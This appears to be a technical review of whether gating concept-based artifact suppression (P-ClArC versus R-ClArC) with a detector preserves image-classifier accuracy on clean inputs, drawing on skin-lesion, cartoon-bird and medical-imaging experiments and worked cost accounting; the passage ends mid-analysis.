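# Whether suppressing an artifact only where a detector finds it reduces accuracy loss on clean data

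## Artifacts, suppression and the loss on clean inputs

An image classifier learns whatever features correlate with the label in its training data, including some that are not a valid reason for the prediction. These invalid features are called artifacts. Engineers can suppress an artifact after training by changing the model's internal activations so that the artifact influences the output less. Suppression avoids retraining, but it can make the model less accurate on clean inputs, which never contained the artifact. An obvious remedy is to run a detector first and suppress only where it finds the artifact. It is not yet clear whether this prevents the loss of accuracy or whether the detector's mistakes cause a loss instead.

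### Coloured patches in skin images

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps a public archive of skin-lesion photographs that many groups use to train cancer classifiers. Some of the photographs show elliptical coloured patches, used for calibrating colour, next to the lesion. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) pointed out that roughly half of the benign images have a patch and none of the malignant images do. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) counted patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. Because every image with a patch is benign in data like this, training rewards a network for treating a patch as a sign that the lesion is benign.

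Nauta and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard image network, on these photographs and then pasted patches into malignant test images. Sensitivity, the share of cancers the network catches, fell from 0.886 to 0.191, a loss of nearly four in five of the cancers it had caught before. The patch itself caused the drop, since they had excluded images where it overlapped the lesion, and filling the same spots with artificial skin did not produce large drops. Newer models can learn the shortcut too. *S²COPE* (2026) reports a similar test on a simple classifier on top of a frozen vision-language model, where pasted patches caused errors on 74.9% of the malignant images it had previously classified correctly.

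### Finding a direction for the artifact

Suppressing the patch inside the network requires finding how the network represents it. Each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, its activations, and a list of d numbers is a point in a space with d dimensions. A linear probe is a classifier that tries to split those points with a flat boundary, for example with patch on one side and no patch on the other. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) called the direction perpendicular to such a boundary a concept activation vector, or CAV. Moving a point along the CAV brings it closer to the side where images with the concept lie.

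To fit a CAV, a researcher collects examples with and without the artifact, records the network's activations on both sets at one chosen layer, and trains the probe on those activations. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, are the CAV. This procedure produces a vector even when both sets are random photographs, so Kim and colleagues repeated the fit, typically 500 times, and discarded vectors that gave inconsistent results.

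In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) advise taking both sets of examples from a single class. If the patch images are all benign and the others are a mixture, the probe can separate them partly by telling benign from malignant, and the vector then points partly toward "benign". Even within one class, a linear classifier uses unrelated signals that help it separate the sets, so its weights can stray from the artifact's true direction, as Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) showed in *Navigating Neural Space*.

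### What projection does to an activation

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, turned the CAV into a correction. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic while reading its examiner's body language.) Their Projective Class Artifact Compensation, or P-ClArC, inserts one extra step after the chosen layer and leaves the network's weights alone:

h' = h − v vᵀ(h − m)

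Here h is the activation of the current input, v is the CAV with length 1, and m is a reference point, usually the mean activation of clean inputs. The term vᵀ(h − m) measures how far h is from m along v, and the formula subtracts that much of v from h. Afterwards every input has the same component along v as m, and everything perpendicular to v is unchanged. This suppression is ungated because the step runs on every input.

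In a made-up example, a layer has two numbers. The first rises when a patch is present, and the second rises with an irregular outline. A network that has learned the shortcut classifies a lesion as malignant when the second number exceeds the first. The CAV is v = (1, 0) and the clean mean is m = (1, 1.5). A malignant lesion with a patch gives h = (4, 3), which the network wrongly classifies as benign. The component of h − m = (3, 1.5) along v is 3, and suppression subtracts it to give h' = (4, 3) − 3 × (1, 0) = (1, 3). The second number is now larger, so the network correctly classifies the lesion as malignant.

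Suppression leaves a clean malignant lesion at (1, 3) unchanged, because its first number already equals the mean. Anders and colleagues need this to be roughly true of all clean inputs. They assume that every other concept lies perpendicular to v, which they describe as a strong assumption and which implies that clean inputs hardly vary along v. Suppose instead that pale skin also raises the first number and is fair evidence of a benign lesion in this data. The first number still averages 1 across the clean images, but it now varies around that average.

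| Input | Before | Network's call | After | Network's call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, with patch | (4, 3) | benign, wrong | (1, 3) | malignant, right |
| Malignant, clean, average paleness | (1, 3) | malignant, right | (1, 3) | malignant, right |
| Benign, clean, very pale | (3, 2) | benign, right | (1, 2) | malignant, wrong |
| Malignant, clean, hardly pale | (−1, 0) | malignant, right | (1, 0) | benign, wrong |

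The last two rows show collateral damage, which is the loss of correct predictions because suppression also disturbs information that the task needs. The projection resets an input's position along v regardless of what caused it, so it suppresses the pale skin along with the patch.

If a network's remaining layers are linear, with score wᵀh + b, projection changes the score by −(wᵀv) × vᵀ(h − m). The factor wᵀv measures how strongly the network uses the direction v, and it is largest in the networks that most need correcting. The factor vᵀ(h − m) is the input's distance from the clean mean along v. It averages to zero over the clean inputs that define m, so the average clean score can stay the same while individual predictions flip in both directions. A stable average is therefore weak evidence that projection does not harm predictions on clean inputs.

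### How large the loss gets

Early evidence suggested that the assumption would not always hold. Kim and colleagues had noticed that the CAVs of related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption on ISIC2019, a set of 25,331 lesion images in eight classes, using a ResNet18 network and a CAV for bright light reflections. The clean images varied along this CAV. Those with pale skin or white skin patches scored high, and the researchers thought these features could matter for the diagnosis.

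A second experiment used synthetic birds and a network trained so that a green box in the scene always meant class 1. Clean class 1 birds, with no box in the scene, also lay far along the green-box direction, and projection pushed them toward class 0 or across the boundary.

On ISIC2019 they then suppressed three artifacts together (reflections, band-aids and skin markings) on every image. Accuracy on clean images fell from 83.3% to 61.0% for ResNet18, from 79.5% to 63.8% for VGG16, and from 85.3% to 51.5% for EfficientNet-B0, which had been the most accurate of the three. EfficientNet-B0's F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms, dropped from 82.0 to 8.5. It seems the corrected network had almost stopped telling lesions apart. A model that gave every image the same label would also have an F1 score of 8.5, if F1 is a plain average over the eight classes and that label's class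 makes up 51.5% of the images.

Other studies found much smaller losses on clean inputs. Anders and colleagues suppressed one artifact at a time in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and tested it on 100 of the classes. On unaltered images, the average class scores, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, shifted by at most 0.03, and accuracy barely changed. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reports that several corrections, including P-ClArC, raised accuracy on test images with an inserted artifact and kept it high on clean ones.

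So ungated projection does not always reduce accuracy on clean images. One plausible reason the results differ is that Bareeva and colleagues removed three directions at once, and a clean image can differ from the mean along any of them. Delzer and Bender expect harm especially when the dataset is small or the network's features are entangled, and they emphasize the choice of layer. The band-aid experiment of Anders and colleagues, also on ISIC 2019, supports them on the choice of layer. When the projection was applied at a late layer, heatmaps of the pixels that drive the prediction showed the network relying less on the band-aid and more on the mole. At an earlier layer, the network often relied less on the mole as well. They reported the network's accuracy before correction, 82.15%, but no clean accuracy after it, so the effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

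Both Bareeva and colleagues and Delzer and Bender point out that, even with a well-chosen layer and an accurate v, suppression can remove useful information, because an artifact for one class can be good evidence for another. A classifier may identify horses by the striped hurdles at show-jumping events, but suppressing stripes in every image removes the best way to recognise a zebra.

### Gates, and what to measure

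If the damage comes from resetting clean inputs, the natural repair is to leave them alone. A gate attempts this with a detector that decides, for each input x, whether the artifact is present:

h' = h − g(x) v vᵀ(h − m), where g(x) = 1 if the detector flags x and g(x) = 0 otherwise.

Suppression can be gated so that it applies only where a detector finds the artifact. Bareeva and colleagues call their version of this reactive correction. The detector can be as simple as another linear probe on the same activations. Gated suppression has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the artifact is present and whether the detector reports it.

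| | Detector flags the input | Detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Input contains the artifact | True positive: projection runs and the artifact loses influence | False negative: the network runs as trained, shortcut included |
| Input is clean | False positive: projection runs, with the same risk as in the ungated case | True negative: activation and prediction stay exactly as they were |

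The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of artifact-bearing inputs that it misses. With medical images, these are easy to confuse with diagnostic errors, but a false positive here is a clean photograph flagged for a patch, whatever the lesion's diagnosis. The classifier can still be wrong after a true positive, because projection can reset useful information in an artifact-bearing image as it can in a clean one, a limit that Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge.

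Judging a gate takes two accuracies, one over the clean inputs and one over the artifact-bearing inputs. Overall accuracy mixes them according to prevalence p, the share of all inputs that contain the artifact:

overall accuracy = p × artifact-bearing accuracy + (1 − p) × clean accuracy

Overall accuracy on a test set that mixes images with and without the artifact can hide a large difference between the two groups. The uncorrected network of Nauta and colleagues recognised 75.0% of the benign test images as benign. It recognised 99.9% of those with patches, which make up 46% of the benign images, but only 53.7% of those without.

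Not all of that gap comes from the shortcut. When Nauta and colleagues erased the patches from the benign images, the network still classified 78.8% of them correctly, far more than 53.7%. They suspect that patches tend to occur in the easier photographs. The difference in accuracy between clean images and images with artifacts is therefore a poor measure of what suppression does. Measuring the accuracy lost on clean images requires testing the same clean images before and after suppression.

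Accuracy on images with the artifact also needs careful interpretation, because in an ordinary test set the artifact still appears with its usual label, so relying on it can still give the right answer. On such images, Bareeva and colleagues' ResNet18 scored 80.4% both before and after ungated projection. When they superimposed a reflection on every test image, regardless of class, the uncorrected network scored 50.1%. Projection should have helped here, but it lowered accuracy to 45.1%.

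Accuracy on a biased test set may fall only because the model has lost a shortcut, so clean inputs are scored separately. Anders and colleagues expect such a fall whenever a model successfully unlearns an artifact, and their results on Adience, a set of face photographs, show how hard it is to interpret. Their network distinguished men from women with 94.02% accuracy, relying partly on shirt collars, and projection lowered that figure. Among the pictures of women, projection at a late layer corrected 3.1% of those the network had misclassified and introduced errors in 0.9% of those it had classified correctly, but the second group was far larger.

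In a related test, they first pushed all the activations in the collar direction and then applied the projection. The average probability for "female" rose from 0.49 before either step to 0.60 after both. They reasoned that either the network had relied heavily on collars, or the vector also carried other, possibly valid, features of male faces that tend to appear alongside collars. Comparing accuracy on the faces without collars before and after the projection would have helped distinguish these explanations.

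## The case that gating preserves clean accuracy

Gating limits the loss of clean accuracy in a way that ungated projection does not. An input that the gate does not flag keeps its original prediction, so clean accuracy cannot drop by more than the share of clean inputs that the gate flags, however badly the projection performs.

Bareeva and colleagues also argue that gating would help even if the CAV were perfect. A rule about when to use the vector might solve the problem of the zebra's stripes, which a better vector cannot.

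The guarantee alone does not show that a gate is useful, since a gate that never activates preserves clean accuracy completely and corrects nothing. Tests should check whether the same gate both leaves clean inputs unchanged and corrects predictions on inputs with the artifact.

### How the gate decides

The method that Bareeva and colleagues propose is Reactive Class Artifact Compensation, or R-ClArC, which adds a gate to the P-ClArC projection. The engineer prepares a list of known artifacts, a CAV for each, and a rule that takes an input and returns the artifacts to suppress. At prediction time the procedure has four steps:

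1. The network processes the input as usual, which gives a predicted class and the activations at the chosen layer.
2. The rule uses this information to select artifacts from the list.
3. If it selects none, the original prediction stands.
4. If it selects any, the projection removes their directions from the activations, and the layers after the chosen one run again on the result.

The main extra cost is running the later layers a second time on flagged inputs.

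When the rule selects several artifacts, the projection has to remove several directions at once. Put their CAVs side by side as the columns of a matrix V, and let m be the mean activation of examples with none of the selected artifacts. The corrected activation is the point closest to h that has the same component as m along every selected CAV:

h' = h − V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ(h − m)

The factor (VᵀV)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between the CAVs, so the projection does not subtract a shared part twice. With a single CAV of length 1, VᵀV equals 1 and the formula reduces to ordinary P-ClArC.

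Removing two directions also removes every combination of them, including their difference. The paper's appendix illustrates this with a three-dimensional toy example. Clean class 1 points lie around (0, 8, 0) and class 2 points around (6, 1, 1). Two artifacts occur in class 1, shifting points to around (1, 8, 8) and (1, 1, 8). These two clusters differ only in the second coordinate, so if both CAVs start from the same clean points, removing the pair erases that coordinate for every input. But the second coordinate also helps to separate the classes, and after ungated projection many class 2 points end up on the wrong side of the boundary. The gated versions leave most of them where they were. Gating therefore becomes more useful as the number of artifacts grows, because it removes only the directions selected for that input.

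Bareeva and colleagues tested three rules:

- **Predicted class.** The engineer links each artifact to the classes it tends to appear with, and the gate suppresses the artifact whenever the network predicts one of those classes. This needs no detector.
- **Detected artifact.** A separate linear probe for each artifact reads the activations and decides whether the artifact is present.
- **Both.** The gate suppresses an artifact only if the probe finds it and the predicted class is one of those linked to it.

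They also describe more selective rules that they did not test. One would suppress an artifact only when an attribution method, which estimates how much each feature contributed to the output, indicates that the network used it. Another would sort predictions into known strategies and correct the undesirable ones, and a third would leave the decision to a human expert.

The predicted-class rule is the crudest of those tested because it flags every clean input that the network assigns to a linked class. It can still work well if the artifact does harm only by pushing inputs into that class, since inputs assigned to other classes have not been affected in this way.

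### Planted objects in cartoon birds

The FunnyBirds framework assembles cartoon birds from interchangeable parts and renders them in 3D scenes. Bareeva and colleagues used it to build two datasets in which they knew which images contained an artifact.

The green-box dataset has two classes of bird, with 5,000 images of each for training and validation. The researchers put a green box into a third of the class 0 training images and changed the labels of those images to class 1. The test images have correct labels, so a network that relies on the box will misclassify class 0 images that contain one.

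The other dataset has ten classes with 1,000 images each, and ten background objects serve as artifacts. Half of the class 0 images contain between one and ten of these objects, and no other class has any. Classes 0 to 3 differ only in their beaks, so the network can easily learn to rely on the objects instead of the beaks.

The researchers trained ResNet18, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 on each dataset and applied the corrections after the last convolutional layer. They compared each gate with the uncorrected network and with ungated projection. Each cell in the table gives the percent accuracy on clean birds, then on birds with the artifact.

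| Dataset | Network | Uncorrected | Ungated | Gated by class | Gated by artifact | Gated by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green box | ResNet18 | 98.8 / 12.1 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 |
| Green box | VGG16 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 59.9 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 95.2 / 3.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 |
| Green box | EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 91.6 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 99.4 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 |
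| Ten objects | ResNet18 | 93.3 / 100.0 | 3.6 / 100.0 | 93.3 / 100.0 | 92.6 / 100.0 | 93.3 / 100.0 |
| Ten objects | VGG16 | 91.8 / 97.0 | 4.6 / 100.0 | 91.8 / 97.0 | 87.6 / 100.0 | 91.8 / 97.0 |
| Ten objects | EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 / 97.0 | 10.7 / 0.0 | 83.4 / 0.0 | 82.9 / 1.5 | 83.4 / 1.5 |

On clean bird images, ungated projection lost between 7.8 and 89.7 percentage points of accuracy, while the gate that required both conditions lost none in four of the six cases and at most 3.2 points in the other two. As the researchers suppressed more of the ten objects in VGG16, the gated networks kept far more of their clean accuracy than the ungated one.

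The class rule alone failed badly in one case. In the green-box ResNet18, it triggered the projection on nearly all the clean class 1 birds, whose activations lie far along the box's CAV, and the projection changed their predicted class to 0. Requiring the probe to detect a box as well prevented this.

The results on birds with the artifact are harder to interpret. For the green-box ResNet18, the artifact gate raised accuracy on birds with a box from 12.1% to 97.0% and lowered accuracy on clean birds by only 1.2 points. But the reported scores fit a test set with 167 clean birds and 33 birds with a box, all 33 of them in class 0. A network that called every bird in that set class 0 would get 67 of the clean birds right (40.1%) and all 33 of the others, and the ungated network scored exactly this. The gated network applies the same projection to every bird it flags, so it presumably calls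 all of those class 0 too. In effect, the correction replaced "a box means class 1" with "a box means class 0", and the test set seems to have had no class 1 birds with a box that would have revealed the new mistake.

In VGG16 the projection pushed birds the other way, toward class 1. Without gating, the network scored 59.9%, which is what it would get by predicting class 1 for every bird. As expected, the artifact gate reduced accuracy on birds with a box from 27.3% to 3.0%. The class rule did not change accuracy, because pushing a bird toward class 1 has no effect if the network already predicts class 1. EfficientNet-B0 did not recover accuracy on birds with a box either. Gating therefore protected accuracy on clean birds in all three networks, but it restored accuracy on birds with a box in only one, and the reason for that improvement is doubtful.

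The ten objects indicate the correct class, so accuracy on birds with these objects is weak evidence about whether a model relies on them, but it can still reveal harm from suppression. In EfficientNet-B0, gated suppression reduced this accuracy from 97.0% to 1.5% or less while accuracy on clean birds fell by less than four points, so testing only on clean birds would not have revealed the harm.

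Bareeva and colleagues also measured reliance on the artifact more directly, using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the prediction among the image's pixels, and they calculated the share that fell on the artifact. In the green-box VGG16, this share fell from 22.7% to 11.8% with ungated projection and to 9.9% with the artifact gate. Yet the artifact gate made that network's predictions on birds with a box worse. Because a lower share can accompany wrong predictions, relevance scores cannot replace measuring accuracy on inputs with the artifact.

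### Reflections, band-aids and skin markings

Of the three natural artifacts that Bareeva and colleagues suppressed on ISIC2019, band-aids tend to appear with ordinary moles, reflections with benign keratoses (harmless growths), and skin markings with both. The class rule therefore suppresses band-aids and markings when the network predicts a mole, and markings and reflections when it predicts a keratosis. Since neither class is melanoma, the rule cannot change the prediction for a photograph that the network already classifies as melanoma, which is desirable in a cancer classifier.

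To test the networks on an artifact that no longer matched the label, the researchers cut reflections out of real photographs and blended one into every test image. They made the CAVs from 1,000 clean images and copies of those images with an artifact added. These pairs gave better vectors than ordinary dataset samples did, but the vectors were still far from exact. For ResNet18, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between each CAV and the real change in activations when the artifact was added, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.617 for reflections and 0.406 for both band-aids and markings. Some of the harm from ungated projection may therefore come from removing the wrong direction. If so, better vectors would leave less harm for a gate to prevent.

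The table gives the percent accuracy on clean test images, images with a natural artifact, and images with an added reflection.

| Network | Test images | Uncorrected | Ungated | Gated by class | Gated by artifact | Gated by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| ResNet18 | Natural artifact | 80.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| ResNet18 | Added reflection | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
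| VGG16 | Clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| VGG16 | Natural artifact | 78.6 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| VGG16 | Added reflection | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Natural artifact | 83.9 | 60.7 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 58.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Added reflection | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |

Here, too, gating recovered nearly all the clean accuracy. With both conditions, the three networks stayed within 0.9 points of their uncorrected scores, whereas ungated projection had lowered those scores by between 15.7 and 33.8 points. EfficientNet-B0's F1 score on clean images was 81.2 with this gate, compared with 8.5 under ungated projection.

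The natural-artifact rows probably cover only 56 photographs, since all their percentages are multiples of 1/56, and the differences for ResNet18 amount to a single image. EfficientNet-B0's drop from 47 correct to 33 or 34 under every gate is too large to dismiss in this way. With the artifact gate, both accuracy and F1 on these images were identical to the ungated network's, as expected if the gate fired on essentially all of them and the projection did its usual damage. The gate prevented that damage on clean images but did not reduce it on images where the gate fired.

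The hardest test adds a reflection to every image, and the rule that did best on it was different from the one that did best on clean accuracy. The class rule improved on the uncorrected network in all three cases, by 7.8 to 27.6 points. The artifact gate gained 7.5 points in VGG16, where ungated projection gained 36.7, and did slightly worse than no correction in ResNet18. The ResNet18 result contradicts the paper's general claim that R-ClArC consistently beats the uncorrected networks on these images, unless the claim refers only to the best rule for each network.

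Bareeva and colleagues attribute VGG16's poor recovery to gates that failed to fire. The relevance scores fit this explanation. On the images with an added reflection, the artifact accounted for 46.3% of VGG16's prediction before correction, 21.1% after ungated projection, 27.2% with the class rule and 38.6% with the artifact gate. These figures don't give a miss rate, though, because ungated projection removed all three artifacts, while the gate removed only those it found.

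For VGG16, the class rule was one point worse than the artifact gate on clean images but 20.1 points better on images with an added reflection. The artifact gate looks fine if reflections are rare and usually appear with their familiar class, but the class rule is probably safer if they might appear with any class. For ResNet18, the class rule was best on both kinds of images.

We know little about how well the probes worked, because Bareeva and colleagues report only the probes' overall accuracy on held-out examples, without separate false positive and false negative rates. That accuracy ranged from 88.6% to 100% across both bird datasets and the skin images. However, the examples contained up to five without the artifact for each one with it, and at that ratio a probe that never fired would score 83%. They also don't vary the threshold at which a probe fires, so the table shows only one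 point on each gate's trade-off. Finally, they don't report how much the accuracy figures would vary if they trained the networks again.

The artifacts were also easy to detect. The green box and the ten objects had fixed positions relative to the bird, and the researchers chose the skin artifacts because they were already identifiable in the data. An artifact that no one has labelled, or one that blends into the lesion, would be a harder test of the idea.

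### Tests since 2024

The most useful follow-up is *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2025. Three of its four authors had worked on R-ClArC, so it extends the evidence but is not an independent replication. It improves on the original experiment by adding the artifact to test images from every class, so a correction that simply attached a new label to the artifact would score badly.

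The researchers added one artifact to each dataset: a black circle like the view through a microscope in 20% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a timestamp in 10% of the diseased images in HyperKvasir (pictures from inside the digestive tract), and extra brightness in 10% of the CheXpert chest X-rays that showed an enlarged heart. They then compared P-ClArC with a reactive version. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* describes the reactive version as acting only on inputs that meet a condition, such as the CAV detecting the artifact. Each cell below gives percent accuracy on clean test images, then on test images with the artifact added.

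| Network | Dataset | Uncorrected | Ungated | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ISIC2019 | 85 / 25 | 42 / 58 | 84 / 59 |
| VGG16 | HyperKvasir | 97 / 67 | 78 / 88 | 97 / 89 |
| VGG16 | CheXpert | 83 / 53 | 77 / 78 | 83 / 78 |
| ResNet50 | ISIC2019 | 87 / 28 | 82 / 59 | 87 / 60 |
| ResNet50 | HyperKvasir | 97 / 62 | 83 / 92 | 97 / 92 |
| ResNet50 | CheXpert | 81 / 44 | 72 / 76 | 81 / 76 |

This is the best evidence for gating so far. Ungated projection reduced accuracy on clean images by 5 to 43 points, while gated projection reduced it by at most one. On images with the artifact, gated projection was as accurate as ungated projection or slightly more accurate in all six cases. Unlike the bird experiment, these results show that the correction helps and that gating keeps this benefit while avoiding almost all the accuracy loss on clean images.

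They also depend on artifacts that were very easy to find. In VGG16 and ResNet50, a randomly chosen image with one of these artifacts scored higher along the CAV than a randomly chosen clean image at least 93% of the time, and practically always for brightness. The study also examined natural artifacts, including rulers and pacemakers, but compared the accuracy of gated and ungated projection only for planted ones.

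In some settings, ungated projection did not reduce clean accuracy, so a gate could not help preserve it. This was true on all three datasets for a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network. Both gated and ungated projection raised its accuracy on ISIC2019 images with the black circle only from 27% to 30%. On PTB-XL, a collection of heart recordings, the researchers added static noise to half of the recordings with one heart condition. When they added the noise to test recordings, the uncorrected network wrongly reported that condition in 43% of the recordings without the condition. Both gated and ungated projection cut this to 2%, with no loss of accuracy on clean recordings. In these settings, the gate added a component that could fail and brought no measurable benefit.

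Gating also does not make the projection itself better at repair. ResNet50 with gated projection reached 60% on ISIC2019 images with the black circle, against 87% on clean ones. The same study tested RR-ClArC, which briefly retrains the network with a penalty for using the artifact's direction, and it reached 76% with the artifact and 86% without it. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* plausibly attributes the difference to retraining, without which a network that loses a shortcut has no opportunity to learn another way of making the prediction. RR-ClArC is therefore also an alternative to gated projection for someone able to retrain. It needs no detector at prediction time, and its clean accuracy in this case was one point lower than with gated projection.

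Work from other groups gives more evidence of the accuracy loss than of whether gating prevents it. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) added artificial patterns to images of one class and found that P-ClArC narrowed the accuracy gap between images with and without the pattern, but reduced clean accuracy to unacceptable levels. Its ClArC baselines were P-ClArC and a variant that fine-tunes the network, and did not include a reactive version. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) likewise chose P-ClArC and RR-ClArC to represent this family of methods. The reproducibility study by Delzer and Bender describes R-ClArC as a further advance but leaves it out of the experiments because it was too recent.

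There therefore seem to be no independent replications of R-ClArC, and there is little published criticism of it. Some later papers try to reduce the same collateral damage in other ways. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) makes the CAVs for different concepts closer to perpendicular, without a gate. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) is closer to reactive correction because its method, Evidence Reset, also adapts to each input. It chooses the layer at which to intervene, on the grounds that information from a visual cue spreads beyond its original location as the network processes the image, and local correction then stops working. This worked better than intervening at a fixed layer and left the cue with less influence. The result supports adapting the correction to each input, but Evidence Reset adapts the layer rather than deciding, as R-ClArC does, whether to correct the input at all.

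## The case that gating moves the cost onto detector errors

Gating protects clean inputs and corrects the others only as well as its detector can tell them apart. A critic could therefore argue that the accuracy loss from suppression remains, but now comes from the detector's false positives and false negatives.

No published paper seems to make this case in full. Bareeva and colleagues come closest, acknowledging in their limitations section that a gate can miss artifacts and that projection can harm the images it corrects. The rest of the case is inferred from general work on cost-sensitive decisions and from studies of probes. Simple accounting shows how much of the case can be right.

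### What each error costs

Let p be the prevalence of the artifact, f the detector's false positive rate, and s its sensitivity, the share of artifact-bearing inputs that it flags. Its false negative rate is then 1 − s. Let L be the average accuracy lost when the projection runs on a clean input, and G the average accuracy gained when it runs on an artifact-bearing one. Both are net figures, so either can be negative. If the projection turns 8 of every 100 clean predictions from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right, L is 6 percentage points.

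The gated and uncorrected networks agree on every input that the gate leaves alone, so only flagged inputs can make their accuracies differ. The gate correctly flags a share ps of all inputs, and accuracy on those rises by G. It wrongly flags a share (1 − p)f, and accuracy on those falls by L. Therefore

gated − uncorrected = psG − (1 − p)fL

where L and G are averages over the flagged inputs.

The gated and ungated networks agree on every flagged input, because both apply the same projection there. They differ on the clean inputs that the gate spares, a share (1 − p)(1 − f), and on the artifacts that it misses, a share p(1 − s):

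gated − ungated = (1 − p)(1 − f)L − p(1 − s)G

Here L and G are averages over the unflagged inputs. With several artifacts, this equation is only approximate, because a gate may remove fewer directions from an input than ungated projection does.

On clean inputs alone, the loss under gating is fL. Since L cannot exceed 100 points, the loss cannot exceed f, which is the guarantee from the previous section.

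The equations also show that, with a single artifact, ungated projection would break every clean prediction that gated projection breaks. The detector's false positives therefore leave some of that damage in place but add none. "Moves the cost" is not quite the right description, because the new errors come only from the detector's misses, where the gated network fails to make a repair that ungated projection would have made.

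### A worked example

Suppose 5% of photographs contain the artifact, and the detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of clean photographs. Projection lowers accuracy by an average of 6 points on clean photographs (L) and raises it by 30 points on those with the artifact (G). Suppose also that the detector's errors are unrelated to how much an input would gain or lose, so L and G are the same for flagged and unflagged inputs.

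Gating then reduces the loss on clean photographs from 6 points to 5% of 6, or 0.3 points. Over all photographs, gating beats ungated projection by 0.95 × 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 0.10 × 30, or about 5.3 points, and beats the uncorrected network by about 1.1 points.

In a batch of 20,000 photographs, 19,000 are clean and 1,000 contain the artifact. The detector flags 950 of the clean photographs and 900 of those with the artifact, so just over half of the flagged photographs are clean. The table shows the change in the number of correct predictions on this batch compared with the uncorrected network. The last row, explained below, drops the assumption that errors are independent.

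| Strategy | Lost on clean photographs | Gained on artifact-bearing photographs | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ungated projection | 1,140 | 300 | −840 |
| Gated, errors independent of harm | 57 | 270 | +213 |
| Gated, wrongly flagged photographs lose 40 points each | 380 | 270 | −110 |

The ranking depends on prevalence, because as artifacts become more common, there are fewer clean photographs to protect and the detector misses more artifacts. With the same error rates and the same L and G, ungated projection is more accurate than gating above a prevalence p of about 66%, where 5.7(1 − p) = 3p. Below about 1.1%, correcting wrongly flagged photographs loses more accuracy than the repairs gain, so applying no correction gives the best accuracy.

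About 41% of the skin-lesion images that Nauta and colleagues counted had patches. At that prevalence, gating would still beat ungated projection by about 2 points with these made-up figures. When every test image has an added artifact, a gate can at best match ungated projection, unless projection lowers accuracy on the images the gate misses. This helps explain why VGG16 did worse with the artifact gate than with ungated projection on the images with an added reflection.

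If the detector's errors are independent of harm, the objection fails over most of the range. Gating turns a correction that did more harm than good into a useful one, even though half of the photographs the detector flags are clean. For the objection to hold more widely, the errors would have to fall disproportionately on the inputs where they do the most harm.

The last row of the table keeps the average loss over all clean photographs at 6 points, but under the assumption that accuracy on the wrongly flagged ones falls by 40 points, so that 380 of the 950 lose their correct prediction. Clean loss under gating rises from 0.3 to 2 points, a third of the ungated loss, although the gate flags only a twentieth of the clean photographs. Gating still beats ungated projection by 3.65 points overall, but it is now slightly worse than leaving the network alone. The artifact would have to appear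 in about 7% of photographs for the predictions that gating corrects to offset those it breaks.

A stress test that inserts false triggers at random cannot detect this problem. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) reports such a test on speech models, where response quality fell gradually as false triggers became more frequent. Random triggers are independent of the harm they do, so the test measures only the mild case, in which false triggers are no more common on the inputs they would harm most.

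### Why the wrong inputs may get flagged

There is good reason to expect dependence when the detector and the projection use the same direction. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* ranks images for human annotators by a bias score, vᵀh, which is the activation's component along the CAV. A gate can also use this score, flagging inputs that score above a cut-off. The projection moves an input by vᵀ(h − m), which is the same score minus a constant. The clean inputs that the gate flags therefore have the highest scores, and the projection moves them further than any clean input that scores between the mean and the cut-off.

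For example, a gate using Bareeva and colleagues' vector for reflections would tend to misclassify the palest clean images as containing reflections, and the projection would then remove the most paleness from those images.

How much this matters depends on how harm grows with a score's distance from the mean. Suppose the scores of clean inputs follow a bell curve, the gate flags the top 5%, and ungated projection lowers clean accuracy by 6 points. The table shows the results for four cases.

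| Which clean inputs lose their correct prediction | Loss per wrongly flagged input | Clean loss under gating |
|---|---|---|
| Any, regardless of distance | 6 points | 0.3 points |
| Any, with a chance proportional to the distance moved | 15.5 points | 0.8 points |
| The 6% that move furthest, up or down | 60 points | 3 points |
| The 6% with the highest scores | 100 points | 5 points |

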